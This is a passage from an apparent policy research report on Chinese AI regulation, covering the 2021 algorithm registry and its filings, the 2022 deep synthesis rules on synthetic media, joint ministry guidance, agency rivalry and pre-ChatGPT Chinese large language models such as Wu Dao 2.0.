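The regulation also created a registry, in which companies must describe certain algorithms to the cyberspace regulator. Chinese authorities have long kept similar records of things as varied as building projects and books, and the regulator had started a registry for blockchain services in 2019. The legal scholar Liu Deliang made the earliest known proposal for a registry of algorithms in 2016, after a student died following bogus medical treatment that he had found through an advertisement on Baidu's search engine. Liu argued that without a registry nobody could tell whether Baidu had altered its results for money. During the drafting, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its own agencies use, which helps citizens check on their government. The Chinese registry mainly helps the government check on companies.

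A provider must file within 10 working days of starting the service, report any change within 10 working days, and cancel the filing within 20 working days if the service closes. If the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to accept them and issue a number, which the company must display on its website or app. Because providers file after the service starts, the regulation created a registry rather than a licensing requirement. Officials later used the registry more like a licensing system for chatbots. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based on interviews from 2024, found that the procedures were poorly formalised and kept changing.

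The regulator published the first filings in August 2022. The public can see the algorithm's name and type, where the company uses it, and a short description without technical detail. The regulator keeps the rest of the filing, which is the larger part, private to protect trade secrets. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) examines the user manual that guides companies through the process. Screenshots in the manual show that companies must list the datasets, both open-source and their own, on which they trained the algorithm, state whether its input includes biometric data or information about people's identity, and upload a security assessment report.

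Meituan's public filing deals directly with the complaint about deadlines. The company states that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. A fuller example of this kind of disclosure is Freshippo's *盒马骑手配送算法原理及信息处理情况说明*, a notice from Alibaba's grocery chain with a space for the filing number. It has these parts:

- **Type:** dispatching and decision-making.
- **Principle:** one algorithm estimates the delivery time from the number of boxes and orders, the type of order, the weather and the traffic. A second assigns the order to a rider who is going the right way, has enough time and is not overloaded.
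- **Mechanism:** new riders get easier deliveries. The system allows more time in bad weather or difficult terrain, and a human dispatcher can reassign a batch if a rider reports a problem.
- **Setting and purpose:** the company's app for riders, to help them complete their deliveries.

Freshippo also promises never to aim for the shortest time or "the strictest algorithm", the phrase from the July 2021 guidelines. The notice lists which factors matter but not how much each one counts, how many extra minutes a storm adds, or how often riders are late or injured. It is useful as a public promise that officials or journalists could compare with riders' experience, but an outsider could not use it to test the algorithm.

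The regulator's understanding was limited even with the private files. Sheehan cites a Wall Street Journal report of a meeting where the regulator's officials showed so little grasp of the technical details that ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors.

### Who has to file

Only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilisation capabilities" have to file. These are services that can sway what people think or bring them together to act. The cyberspace regulator had already used this test for online platforms in a 2018 document on security assessments for internet services before applying it to algorithms.

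This test selects systems by their influence over people rather than their technical power. It would cover a simple formula that ranks posts on a large forum, but not a much more capable model that a laboratory used only for its own research, because the regulation covers only services that provide information to users. The regulator also planned to sort providers into grades using similar factors: influence on opinion and mobilisation, type of content, number of users, importance of the data, and how far the algorithm interferes with what users do. It did not list the range of tasks a system can perform, the computing power used in training, or whether people can keep control of the system.

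Companies were unsure who had to file. The first batch included search filters, an app that recommends parenting tips and the delivery platforms' software, none of which is an obvious tool for political mobilisation. The companies may have filed to be safe.

Reach is a sensible criterion for recommendation feeds because a feed with a hundred million users can do far more harm to society than one with a hundred. It works badly for a system that could help one person build a weapon or break into a network, since the harm would not depend on the size of the audience. The regulator's background explains why it already had this test available, but an agency without that background could reasonably have chosen a similar one for recommendation feeds.

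### Information control and real harms

The regulation's history supports Sheehan's view that it grew out of worry about controlling information. The first complaint was that software had taken over a decision the Party wanted to influence, and the drafters kept the 2019 rules' duty to promote approved content. Laskai noticed a similar pattern in 2017, when the government gave contracts to face and voice recognition companies, whose work helped it watch people, but attacked an AI company whose product let readers avoid official news.

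But it is hard to explain the whole text this way. Fake medical treatment and dangerous delivery deadlines had killed people. Many customers also believed that online companies used their data to charge them more. In a Beijing Consumers' Association survey published in March 2022, 87 percent of respondents said this had happened to them. That figure measures suspicion, not proven cases, but it shows why officials could expect a rule on pricing to be popular.

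The two aims also overlap, because a government that fears unrest has reason to remove the causes of public anger. The treatment of delivery workers is an example. While officials wrote rules for the platforms, police detained the leaders of riders' strikes. They arrested a prominent organiser shortly after a rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages in January 2021. The state wanted to improve riders' conditions itself, without letting them organise to demand it. Sheehan similarly argues that the regulation as a whole protects citizens from companies but not from the state.

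The worry about information probably determined which technology China regulated first, which agency led and who had to file. Public anger and the other agencies that signed the regulation then widened its list of harms. The regulation could therefore cover new dangers, as long as they affected many people or an agency pressed for them.

### Enforcement since 2022

The rules' early effects were mostly inside companies. In July 2022 an engineering manager at a delivery platform told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Sheehan could not establish whether riders were better off, and anecdotal evidence suggested that their work was still exhausting and insecure.

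In November 2024 the cyberspace regulator and three other agencies started a national campaign against "typical problems" with platform algorithms. According to Guangming Online's *今天，我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (2025), its six targets included price discrimination, addictive design and information cocoons, which officials were still trying to deal with seven years after the People's Daily series. At a forum in March 2025, large internet companies signed a declaration on using algorithms for good. Douyin, ByteDance's video app for the Chinese market, had opened a trial website explaining its algorithms, and its rival Kuaishou described its new algorithm security committee.

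In Shanghai, the campaign produced more specific results, which the city's market regulator described in a letter to a local legislator, 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025). The public had worried about a feedback loop in how platforms estimate delivery times. A rider who runs a red light arrives sooner, the algorithm learns from the faster trip, and the next rider gets less time. Under official guidance, platforms removed from the data trips that involved traffic violations or were suspiciously short. They also replaced exact arrival times with a range, so that riders would have less reason to rush. Ele.me published nine measures on its algorithms.

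This technical correction to the data behind an algorithm addressed a cause of accidents. It came roughly three years after the regulation took effect and more than four years after the Renwu article.

Officials in Shanghai put further pressure on the city's three main delivery platforms in 2025. A second letter, 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0607号代表建议的答复* (2026), describes how several agencies told them to improve their algorithms and their rules on safety, pay, insurance and working hours. The agencies measured the platforms against a voluntary standard from the national market regulator. Meituan, whose algorithm once rewarded speed, now also gives riders a safety score based partly on accidents and traffic violations. Riders with low scores may get fewer orders or have to take safety training.

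## The 2022 rules on synthetic media

The cyberspace regulator's next rules covered "deep synthesis" (深度合成), the regulatory term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio or video. Official interest began with face-swapped videos in 2019. By the time three agencies signed the regulation in November 2022, it also covered chatbots.

### Face swaps and Zao

In February 2019 an internet user called "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with that of another star, Yang Mi. The clip spread quickly, and viewers argued about copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of AI. According to Sheehan, he removed it and apologised within two days. Sheehan also found that almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research. The first such article, in August 2018, described a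 US military project to detect fake videos.

China's legislature was then drafting a civil code, and in April it considered a ban on faking people's faces and voices. Cao (2019), in *Altering faces via AI deepfake may be outlawed*, quotes the legislator Shen Chunyao, who said that "some authorities" had warned of harm to national security and the public interest as well as to people's rights over their portraits. Shen did not name the authorities. A security specialist at Alibaba told Cao that in 2017 hackers had taken the driving licence details of nearly 100 people and used them with 3D synthesis software to commit fraud.

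The National People's Congress adopted the *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* on 28 May 2020. The code prohibits violating a person's right to their likeness by falsifying their image with information technology, and it gives voices similar protection. Victims can ask a court to stop the offender, but the clause does not make any agency responsible for deepfakes.

Zao, a face-swapping app from a company controlled by the dating platform Momo, appeared at the end of August 2019. It needed only one photograph to put a user's face into a film clip, and it soon topped the rankings for free apps. Tencent's messaging app WeChat blocked links from Zao on 2 September after many users complained about Zao's terms, according to TechNode's *WeChat blocks deep fake app Zao amid data collection concerns* (2019). The terms let the company use their original and altered pictures free of charge,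 permanently and anywhere in the world.

The industry ministry took the first known official action. It called in Zao's creators on 3 September, according to SHINE's *Wow! ZAO changing face of Internet privacy*. The ministry told Momo to follow the rules on personal data, review its user agreements, assess the security of new technologies and prevent fraud, according to China Daily's *Experts: More data security moves likely* (2019). Bloomberg's *Momo Slides After China Launches Probe Into Viral Face-Swap App* (2019) reported that Momo's shares fell 6.6 percent. At this point the industry ministry could plausibly have become the lead agency on deepfakes, with data protection as its main concern.

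### The audiovisual rules of November 2019

The cyberspace regulator wrote the first rules on synthetic media. It issued them with the Ministry of Culture and Tourism and the broadcasting regulator on 18 November 2019, and they took effect on 1 January 2020. The industry ministry did not sign them. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a hasty response to the outcry over Zao.

The rules covered online audio and video, including material made with deep learning or virtual reality. Platforms and users had to label anything made with these technologies that was not genuine, and could not use them for fake news. Platforms also had to use software to detect fabricated material, stop its spread until it carried a label, and correct rumours. A new service needed a security assessment if it had "media attributes" or could mobilise people. The rules did not define "not genuine", so it was unclear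 whether, for example, a video with a beauty filter needed a label.

Zao's users had mostly complained about what the company might do with their faces. The rules banned content that violated someone's privacy or likeness, but did not specifically require consent to edit a face. In a published interview about the rules, an official from the regulator said deepfakes could create risks to political security, national security and public safety, and harm social stability.

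In response to the same technology, the industry ministry asked about data and fraud, while the cyberspace regulator concentrated on fake news and rumours. This difference is good evidence that an agency's remit affects which harms it notices, though the comparison is not exact, because the ministry was correcting one company and the regulator was writing general rules. Officials had also linked deepfakes to national security in April, months before Zao existed, and it is unclear whether the regulator was among Shen's unnamed authorities.

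### How "deepfake" became "deep synthesis"

Tencent owned streaming platforms, a film studio and some of the world's most successful online games, so it had a strong commercial interest in AI-generated media and in avoiding strict rules on it. In May 2020 its policy think tank, Tencent Research Institute, published a report on the technology's commercial prospects. According to Sheehan, the institute called it "amateur and unscientific" to use the word "deepfake" for all AI-generated content, because the word gave useful products a bad name. It proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral term and described uses in entertainment, education and healthcare. It acknowledged the dangers of fraud, misinformation and election interference, but denied that the technology would destroy truth in society and advised governments not to rush.

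Tencent continued to promote the term. In July 2020 the institute announced in the title of an article that "AI deep synthesis" had entered the Civil Code for the first time, although the code's clause on likeness refers only to falsification by information technology. The same month, Karen Hao's *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* (2020) reported on a white paper in which Tencent urged regulators to "be prudent".

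"Deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before the institute's report. The Party's outline of December 2020 still referred to "deep fakes", but in January 2022 the regulator used Tencent's term in the title of its draft. How the term reached the drafters is unknown. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or officials may have adopted a phrase that experts were already using.

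"Deep synthesis" was a milder term than "deepfakes" but much broader. Sheehan suggests that Tencent's report may have partly backfired, because a rule about deepfakes might have covered only faces and voices, while the regulator's definition of deep synthesis included written text and image enhancement. The timing is consistent with this, since the 2019 rules covered only audio and video. But an agency responsible for online information had its own reasons to include text, and it may have planned a broad rule anyway. Tencent's influence on the name is therefore much clearer than its influence on the scope.

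### From the draft to the final regulation

The regulator published its draft on 28 January 2022 with a note explaining why it was needed. The note, which appears in Chinese in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), cites the Party's call for rules on deepfakes. It says criminals were using the technology to spread illegal information, damage reputations and impersonate people for fraud, which harmed the public and even endangered national security and social stability. Sixth Tone's *China Passes Landmark Regulation Targeting 'Deepfakes'* cites a Tsinghua University report that found a tenfold increase in deepfake video content between 2017 and 2021.

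The regulator adopted the final text on 3 November 2022. According to the official Chinese version, the heads of the cyberspace regulator, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security signed it on 25 November, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. The regulator had issued the draft alone and had given oversight only to itself and its local offices. The final version also gave some oversight to the police and to the telecoms authorities, which belong to the industry ministry.

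Some of the changes match the interests of other agencies. The final text requires companies to have systems for preventing telecoms fraud, which the police would want. It also requires ethics review, the science ministry's preferred method, as the rules on recommendation algorithms do. Other changes eased the rules for companies. The draft banned all "false information", but the final version bans only fake news and whatever other laws prohibit. It also drops the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and leaves penalties to other laws.

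The final text also separates companies that offer a service to the public from their "technical supporters", such as a firm that supplies the model behind someone else's app. The draft had counted both as service providers, with the same duties. The final version exempts technical supporters from most content duties but explicitly requires them to file with the algorithm registry. According to the translation in CYRILLA, an online legal database, they follow the filing procedure for service providers. The regulator could therefore obtain information from the company that built a model even if another company ran the app.

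### Duties on the model and duties on the service

The regulation requires providers to "adhere to the correct political direction" and to the correct orientation of public opinion. The table groups the regulation's more specific duties by what they apply to. It is based on AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) and the Chinese text.

| Duty | Who must carry it out | Applies to |
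|---|---|---|
| Manage training data and keep it secure | Service providers and technical supporters | Model |
| Review and test the generating algorithm periodically | Service providers and technical supporters | Model |
| Assess the security of tools that generate or edit faces, voices or certain sensitive subjects | Service providers and technical supporters | Model |
| File a description with the algorithm registry | Service providers that can sway opinion or mobilise people; technical supporters | Model and service |
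| Prompt users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice | Service providers and technical supporters | Service |
| Verify users' real identities | Service providers | Service |
| Check what users enter and what the system produces | Service providers | Service |
| Correct rumours made with the service | Service providers | Service |
| Assess new functions that can sway opinion or mobilise people | Service providers | Service |
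| Add marks that do not affect use, keep logs, and label content that may mislead the public | Service providers | Service |

The 2022 rules only require providers to prompt users to get consent, although Sixth Tone reported that providers had to obtain it themselves. If a user puts a colleague's face into a video, the user must tell the colleague and get their separate consent, and the provider must remind the user to do so.

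A company must add a technical mark, or watermark, to everything its users generate or edit, so that it can identify the material later. It must add a visible label only to content that might confuse or mislead the public, such as a cloned voice, a swapped face or a chatbot imitating a person. For other content, it must offer users a way to add a label. Nobody may remove or hide the marks or labels.

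The duties on the model could have started a different sort of regulation, because they covered the algorithm and its data before anyone published the output. But they were narrow. The regulation defines training data as labelled or benchmark datasets. Developers train large language models mostly on unlabelled text, so a literal reading would exclude most of the data used to train a chatbot.

The security assessment was also designed for deepfakes. A tool needed one if it generated or edited faces, voices or other biometric information, or "special" objects, scenes or other non-biometric information that might affect national security, the nation's image or the public interest. The second category might include a system that only writes text, but its examples suggest pictures of sensitive places or things. Companies also had to review their algorithms periodically, but the regulation did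 not specify which dangers to look for.

### Five days before ChatGPT

The three agency heads signed the regulation five days before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The regulation's definition of deep synthesis included technology for generating text and for "question-and-answer dialogues". The January draft had almost identical wording, so the regulator had proposed to cover chatbots ten months before ChatGPT's release. The regulator did not publish the final text until 11 December, according to *Regulations on the In-Depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), the law firm Sidley's copy of the official page.

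The cyberspace regulator could therefore regulate large language models, but only when a company used them to provide an online information service in China. Like the rules on recommendation algorithms, the regulation did not apply to a laboratory's own research models.

A company with an online chatbot had to verify its users, check their questions and the chatbot's answers for illegal material, and label text that people might mistake for a person's. It did not have to test the model in advance for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack a computer network, or test whether people could keep control of it. The regulation forbids using such services to endanger national security, and officials could suspend a service with serious "information security risks". They could probably have used these powers after discovering a severe misuse.

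The regulator's responsibility for online information helps to explain the wide definition and the narrow duties. The definition included text because text is information, and the duties focused on deception because that is the obvious danger of false information. But the subject itself also helps to explain this focus. Tencent's researchers, who had no regulatory remit to protect, also worried about fraud, misinformation and elections. A different ministry would probably have included much the same harms in a rule on deepfakes, perhaps with more about personal data and less about political direction.

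The regulator soon decided the rules were not enough, and in April 2023 published a draft specifically on generative AI. Sheehan gives several reasons. The 2022 rules were built around deepfakes, and labels that suit a video or recording work less well for text from a language model. Models were also becoming more general-purpose, and the rules did not cover services that operated offline. The regulator had included text generation in its definition, but had not expected the new chatbots to be so capable or popular.

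Later rules kept the labelling duty and made it more detailed. In March 2025 the cyberspace regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued measures on labelling AI-generated content, which use the 2022 list of potentially misleading services to determine who must add visible labels. They also define hidden labels, which companies place in a file's data. Huanqiu's *9月1日起 这些AI内容必须打标识*, published shortly before the measures took effect on 1 September 2025, gives the example of online sellers who advertised chilli seeds with videos of enormous harvests. A security expert said the videos were probably AI-generated, partly because a person in one of them walked backwards straight through the plants.

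## The joint algorithm guidance of September 2021

On 17 September 2021 the cyberspace regulator and eight other bodies, including the science and industry ministries, issued guidance on governing the algorithms behind online services. Three weeks earlier the regulator had published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms, which were still open for public comment. In January 2022 Sheehan called the guidance much more ambitious than those rules because it covered all internet algorithms. The guidance is a guiding opinion without penalties, so it is most useful as evidence of what the regulator and the two ministries would agree to in writing.

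The other signatories were the Party's Central Propaganda Department; the ministries of education, public security, and culture and tourism; and the market and broadcasting regulators. The Propaganda Department comes second on the list, after the cyberspace regulator. The remaining names appear to follow the government's usual ranking of ministries, so the science ministry's place above the industry ministry is weak evidence of its influence.

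### Goals and tasks

DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021) gives the text in English and Chinese. The nine bodies wrote that the unreasonable use of algorithms challenged "ideological security", social fairness and users' rights, in that order. They adopted five principles:

- keep algorithms to the correct political orientation;
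- govern them by law;
- prevent risks, by sorting algorithms into grades and identifying the "high-risk" ones;
- protect users' rights through fairness and transparency;
- promote innovation, especially in algorithms developed in China.

They gave themselves about three years to reach three goals, and divided the work into 15 tasks. The table summarises the main ones.

| Goal | Tasks for officials | Tasks for companies |
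|---|---|---|
| A complete governance mechanism | Write rules and standards, coordinate across agencies, accept complaints from users | Set up systems for algorithm security and ethics review, prepare for emergencies, take responsibility for results |
| A full system of supervision | Monitor algorithms daily, send specialist teams to assess them, run a registry, keep up with new technology, punish violations | File with the registry if their algorithms fall within its scope |
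| An orderly "algorithm ecosystem" | Press companies to be open, support research, prevent abuse | Spread approved values, publish the basic principles, aims and decision criteria of their algorithms, explain results |

The binding rules of December 2021 soon created the registry, but openness took much longer. Those rules required companies to publish the basic principles of their recommendation algorithms from March 2022, with a fine for refusing. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025) reports that the city's internet regulator ordered major platforms to publish the same kind of information in August 2025, nearly a year after the guidance's three-year period ended. This suggests that earlier disclosure had been patchy.

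### The phrases on trust and ethics

Sheehan noticed two new ideas in the guidance, that algorithms should be trustworthy and that companies should set up ethics review committees. He thought the cyberspace regulator was clearly the lead author, but that the other two ministries had probably asked for these additions. Trustworthy AI was a CAICT theme, and ethics committees were a science ministry theme. This is an inference from what each body was doing elsewhere, since no drafting record is public.

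Both ideas are easy to miss in English. The Chinese text calls for the development of algorithms to be "安全可信" (safe and trustworthy), which DigiChina translates as "safe, reliable". It also tells companies to set up a science and technology ethics review system. DigiChina's translation omits this from the list of companies' duties, but the official English summary, Xinhua's *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021), includes it. The Chinese text doesn't mention committees, although a review system would normally need one.

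Sheehan's attribution is stronger for ethics review than for trust. The science ministry had published its draft opinions on ethics, which called for review committees, only seven weeks before the guidance. CAICT's white paper on trustworthy AI came out in the same month as that draft, but the science ministry's expert committee also used the word, making "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信) one of its six basic norms eight days after the guidance appeared. Either ministry could have suggested the word, or the cyberspace regulator could have picked it up from a discussion already under way.

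Ethics review also had more effect on the binding rules. The regulator added it to the final version, which lets officials fine a company that refuses to set up a review system. This made the science ministry's method more enforceable under another agency's regulation than under the ministry's own ethical norms.

The requirement closest to CAICT's work became weaker. In DigiChina's translations, the August draft required companies to make their rules for searching, ranking and recommending more transparent and easier to explain, and officials could fine those that didn't. The final text only encouraged companies to do so. They still had to explain algorithms that had a major influence on users' rights, so some demand for CAICT's expertise remained.

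The two ministries therefore seem to have added methods to the guidance but no new dangers for it to address. According to its final task, abuse of algorithms could create hidden risks in ideology, economic development and social management. The assessment teams were to look for technical flaws and study risks to ideology, fairness and ethics. The nine bodies did not define a "high-risk" algorithm or use the term "artificial intelligence". They told officials to keep studying new technology so that outdated supervision would not itself create risks, an instruction broad enough to cover very capable models. But they applied it only to algorithms in online services, and the two ministries that knew most about AI research and products signed the guidance with that limit.

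### Who signed which documents

All three bodies had signed a joint document before. In July 2020 the Standardization Administration of China, the cyberspace regulator, the NDRC, the science ministry and the industry ministry completed a plan for national AI standards. According to CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2021), they wanted preliminary research on more than 20 important standards by 2021, and a basic system of standards and a platform for testing them by 2023. Security and ethics formed one of the system's eight parts and were meant to apply across the other seven.

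The next table adds that plan and several other documents to Sheehan's 2023 list of governance texts. CAC is the cyberspace regulator, MIIT is the industry ministry and MOST is the science ministry.

| Document | Issuer or lead | Co-signers | Binding on companies? | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, July 2017 | State Council | None | No | AI research, industry and law to 2030 |
| Three-year action plan, December 2017 | MIIT | None | No | AI products and components |
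| Governance principles, June 2019 | Expert committee under MOST | None | No | Responsible AI |
| Audiovisual rules, November 2019 | CAC | Culture ministry, broadcasting regulator | Yes | Online audio and video, including deepfakes |
| Content rules, December 2019 | CAC | None | Yes | Online content, including recommendations |
| AI standards guidelines, July 2020 | Standardization Administration | CAC, NDRC, MOST, MIIT | No | Plan for technical, security and ethics standards |
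| Rule of law outline, December 2020 | Party Central Committee | None | No | Future laws, including on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Algorithm guidance, September 2021 | CAC | Propaganda Department, education ministry, MOST, MIIT, police ministry, culture ministry, market regulator, broadcasting regulator | No | All algorithms in online services |
| Ethical norms, September 2021 | Expert committee under MOST | None | No | Managing, developing, supplying and using AI |
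| Recommendation algorithm rules, December 2021 | CAC | MIIT, police ministry, market regulator | Yes | Feeds, rankings, search, dispatch of work |
| Ethics opinions, March 2022 | General offices of the Central Committee and State Council, from a MOST draft | None | Indirectly, through officials and research grants | Ethics review of research |
| Guidance on new uses of AI, July 2022 | MOST | Education ministry, MIIT, transport ministry, agriculture ministry, health commission | No | Applying AI across the economy |
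| Synthetic media rules, November 2022 | CAC | MIIT, police ministry | Yes | AI-generated or altered content |

The cyberspace regulator led all four of the plainly binding documents. The industry ministry co-signed the two main regulations on algorithms, but the science ministry signed none of the four. The three bodies appear together only on the standards guidelines and the algorithm guidance, neither of which could be used to fine a company. Cai Ming of the law firm Guantao records that the four agencies behind the recommendation rules also ran the national campaign against algorithm abuses that began in November 2024, again without the science ministry.

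### Rivals or partners

This pattern could mean that the three bodies competed to control AI policy and the cyberspace regulator won. Chinese ministries do compete, and Sheehan described them in January 2022 as constantly trying to get the central leadership to adopt their favourite initiatives. He judged that the cyberspace regulator had the "clear upper hand". It had the most developed approach and the most bureaucratic weight, and it suited a government increasingly willing to intervene in technology companies. The science ministry's reliance on self-supervision seemed at odds with this willingness.

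CAICT's white paper, the science ministry's draft opinions, the regulator's draft rules, the joint guidance and the ethical norms all appeared between July and September 2021. The timing could also suggest that the agencies were racing each other, but agencies carrying out instructions from the same leadership would publish at around the same time too. The 2017 plan had set a 2020 target for the first AI regulations and ethical norms, and in December 2020 the Central Committee had asked for rules on recommendation algorithms.

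A more serious problem for this reading is that the science ministry had little reason to want the job. It had no system for supervising online companies, while the industry ministry did. The September guidance went to the industry ministry's provincial telecoms bureaus, and the binding rules describe that ministry as the telecoms authority. Sheehan's 2024 study finds that the agencies that co-issue a final regulation are those that oversee some part of its subject. The industry ministry probably signed more because of its telecoms powers than because of CAICT's product tests, and the science ministry's absence need not mean that it had lost a fight.

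Deepfakes are a better example of possible rivalry, because the industry ministry acted first on Zao but did not sign the rules that followed. Even then, CAICT was helping the cyberspace regulator study the technology.

Sheehan thought the regulator was ahead, but he also argued that the three approaches depended on each other. The regulator would probably need CAICT's tools to judge companies' explanations of their algorithms. Many practical problems with trustworthy AI would first come up inside companies, where the science ministry was encouraging ethics committees.

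Later events support only part of this. Both binding regulations required companies to have ethics review, but neither required a CAICT certificate. When officials needed tests for chatbots in October 2023, the cyberspace regulator's own standards committee, TC260, produced a draft standard. One provision, Sheehan reports, would have limited objectionable content to less than 4 percent of each training dataset. By then the regulator evidently had a source of technical tests other than CAICT.

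The evidence fits an unequal partnership better than a contest. The cyberspace regulator chose the subjects and kept the lead. The science and industry ministries supplied experts and methods, and the industry ministry also brought enforcement powers. This judgement rests mostly on published texts, and evidence about the private stages of drafting could change it.

In Sheehan's account, a draft goes to other bureaus inside the cyberspace regulator and then to other ministries. After public comment, a revised version goes to the ministries again. The science ministry could therefore have commented twice on rules it never signed. It may have objected and lost, got the wording it wanted without needing to sign, or had nothing to say. A signature is also hard to interpret, because an agency may sign willingly, in exchange for a clause, or because the document is non-binding and signing commits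 it to nothing.

The table also leaves out failed proposals because it lists only published documents. It would look the same if one ministry had suggested rules for very capable models and another had blocked them.

### Where the industry ministry took the lead

Sheehan predicted in January 2022 that the balance among the agencies might shift as regulation spread beyond the internet. He suggested that rules on self-driving vehicles or medical AI could give the industry ministry an opening to take charge. In July 2023 he again expected the ministry's role to grow as attention moved from online content to industrial and commercial uses.

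The cyberspace regulator has kept the lead on online services, including the 2023 draft rules on generative AI and the 2025 labelling measures. The industry ministry leads on manufacturing. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), completed in December 2025, lists the industry ministry first among eight issuers and the cyberspace regulator second. The science ministry is not listed. This supports the general forecast, but manufacturing was already the industry ministry's responsibility, and opinions of this kind are not binding regulation.

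AI ethics is a clearer case of one ministry taking over from another. The science ministry led on ethics review until 2023, but the industry ministry led the 2026 measures on it. According to Xinhua, reviewers should examine controllability and trustworthiness, among other things, and *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) presents the measures as a framework for trustworthy AI. The measures combine ethics review and trustworthy AI, which Sheehan had traced to different ministries in 2021.

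Sheehan was therefore right that the industry ministry would lead on some AI rules, though ethics was not one of his examples. The science ministry became less prominent on AI ethics, although he had also suggested in 2023 that it might become more prominent as officials turned to the underlying technology.

The cyberspace regulator gave up much less, because its own procedures can still replace the outside experts' review. Geopolitechs says the 2026 system makes companies submit proof of ethics review when they register an algorithm, but the measures it translates do not require this.

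## Large language models in China before ChatGPT

While the three bodies worked on news feeds, deepfakes, product tests and ethics committees, Chinese laboratories were training large language models. These models learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it, and can then do many tasks, such as translating or answering questions, without separate training for each. Much of the later concern about frontier-model risk involves these models, but before 2023 no Chinese ministry was specifically responsible for them.

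### Four models and their public backers

Chinese large language models were usually compared with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Chinese teams soon built models of a similar size or larger.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Builders | Public backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | 200 billion | Huawei and partners | Peng Cheng Laboratory, Peking University |
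| Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with Tsinghua and other universities | Beijing city and Haidian district governments |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | 260 billion | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | Peng Cheng Laboratory |
| GLM-130B | Trained May to July 2022 | 130 billion | Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu | National Natural Science Foundation |

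Peng Cheng Laboratory is a state laboratory in Shenzhen. The science ministry had an indirect link to GLM-130B through the National Natural Science Foundation, which is under the ministry.

Wu Dao's parameter count is not directly comparable with those of the other models because its builders used a "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the model on each input. Sun, Wang and colleagues wrote in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021) that they knew of no model of this kind that had yet outperformed a conventional one.

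The models were also weak by later standards. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) judged their model's long answers plausible overall but sometimes irrelevant, repetitive or illogical. When they asked it how to train a cat, the answer digressed into advice on litter trays and brushing the cat's teeth. They also wrote that nobody had yet studied the behaviour of such models systematically.

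Developers checked for some problems. The PanGu-α team discarded any web document that contained more than three words from a list of 724 sensitive words. Baidu's team trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan to write "credible and controllable" text, where "controllable" meant that users could set the genre, topic, keywords, sentiment and length. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of the model for bias and toxic language. This work helped with offensive or unreliable text, but it could not show whether a model would help someone attack a computer network.

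### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which built Wu Dao, opened on 14 November 2018. Wang Zhigang, the minister of science and technology, and the mayor of Beijing attended the opening, as Deng (2018) reports in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean*. Deng writes that the academy is under the direction of the city and Haidian district governments. The Beijing Municipal Government names the district and the city's science and technology commission as the academy's founders.

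The science ministry's formal link to the academy was looser. Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018) reports that, on the day the academy opened, the city issued an AI action plan "under the guidance of" the ministry and the municipal government. The ministry had closer links to the academy through individuals. Huang Tiejun of Peking University, the academy's first head, joined the ministry's expert committee on AI governance in 2019. So did Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who drafted the academy's ethical principles.

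The academy also brought in companies, and Huanqiu lists Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Megvii and Meituan among its partners. The cyberspace regulator, which later regulated ByteDance's feeds and Meituan's delivery algorithms, does not appear in any of these accounts of the academy's founding. Of the three bodies, the science ministry was clearly the closest to Wu Dao, but it had only influence at the academy, where the city and district had direct authority.

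A draft call for the first projects in the ministry's AI megaproject, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南征求意见稿*, offered to fund one or two projects in each of seven areas of basic theory. The first area was new kinds of neural network, including ones that people could interpret, but the call presented this as a way to make the networks better at solving practical problems.

Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and the academy's vice-director for academic matters, led more than a hundred researchers working on Wu Dao. BAAI announced version 2.0 on 1 June 2021, and Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) reported that the model had broken Google's record of 1.6 trillion parameters. Tang wanted machines to "think like humans" and go beyond the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person, according to Analytics India Magazine's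 *Wu Dao 2.0*.

The model worked with both text and images. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* also identifies it as the system behind Hua Zhibing, a "virtual student" who could compose music, answer questions and write code. Tang's team had founded Zhipu to develop commercial uses, and was discussing them with Alibaba, the search engine Sogou and the state news agency Xinhua.

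### Wu Dao 2.0 under the rules of November 2022

BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0 before officials had written most of the rules on algorithms and research ethics. To see what those rules required when ChatGPT was released, suppose BAAI had trained the same model in November 2022 and a company had then put it online.

The table covers the main rules in force on 30 November 2022, together with the advisory documents and voluntary tests.

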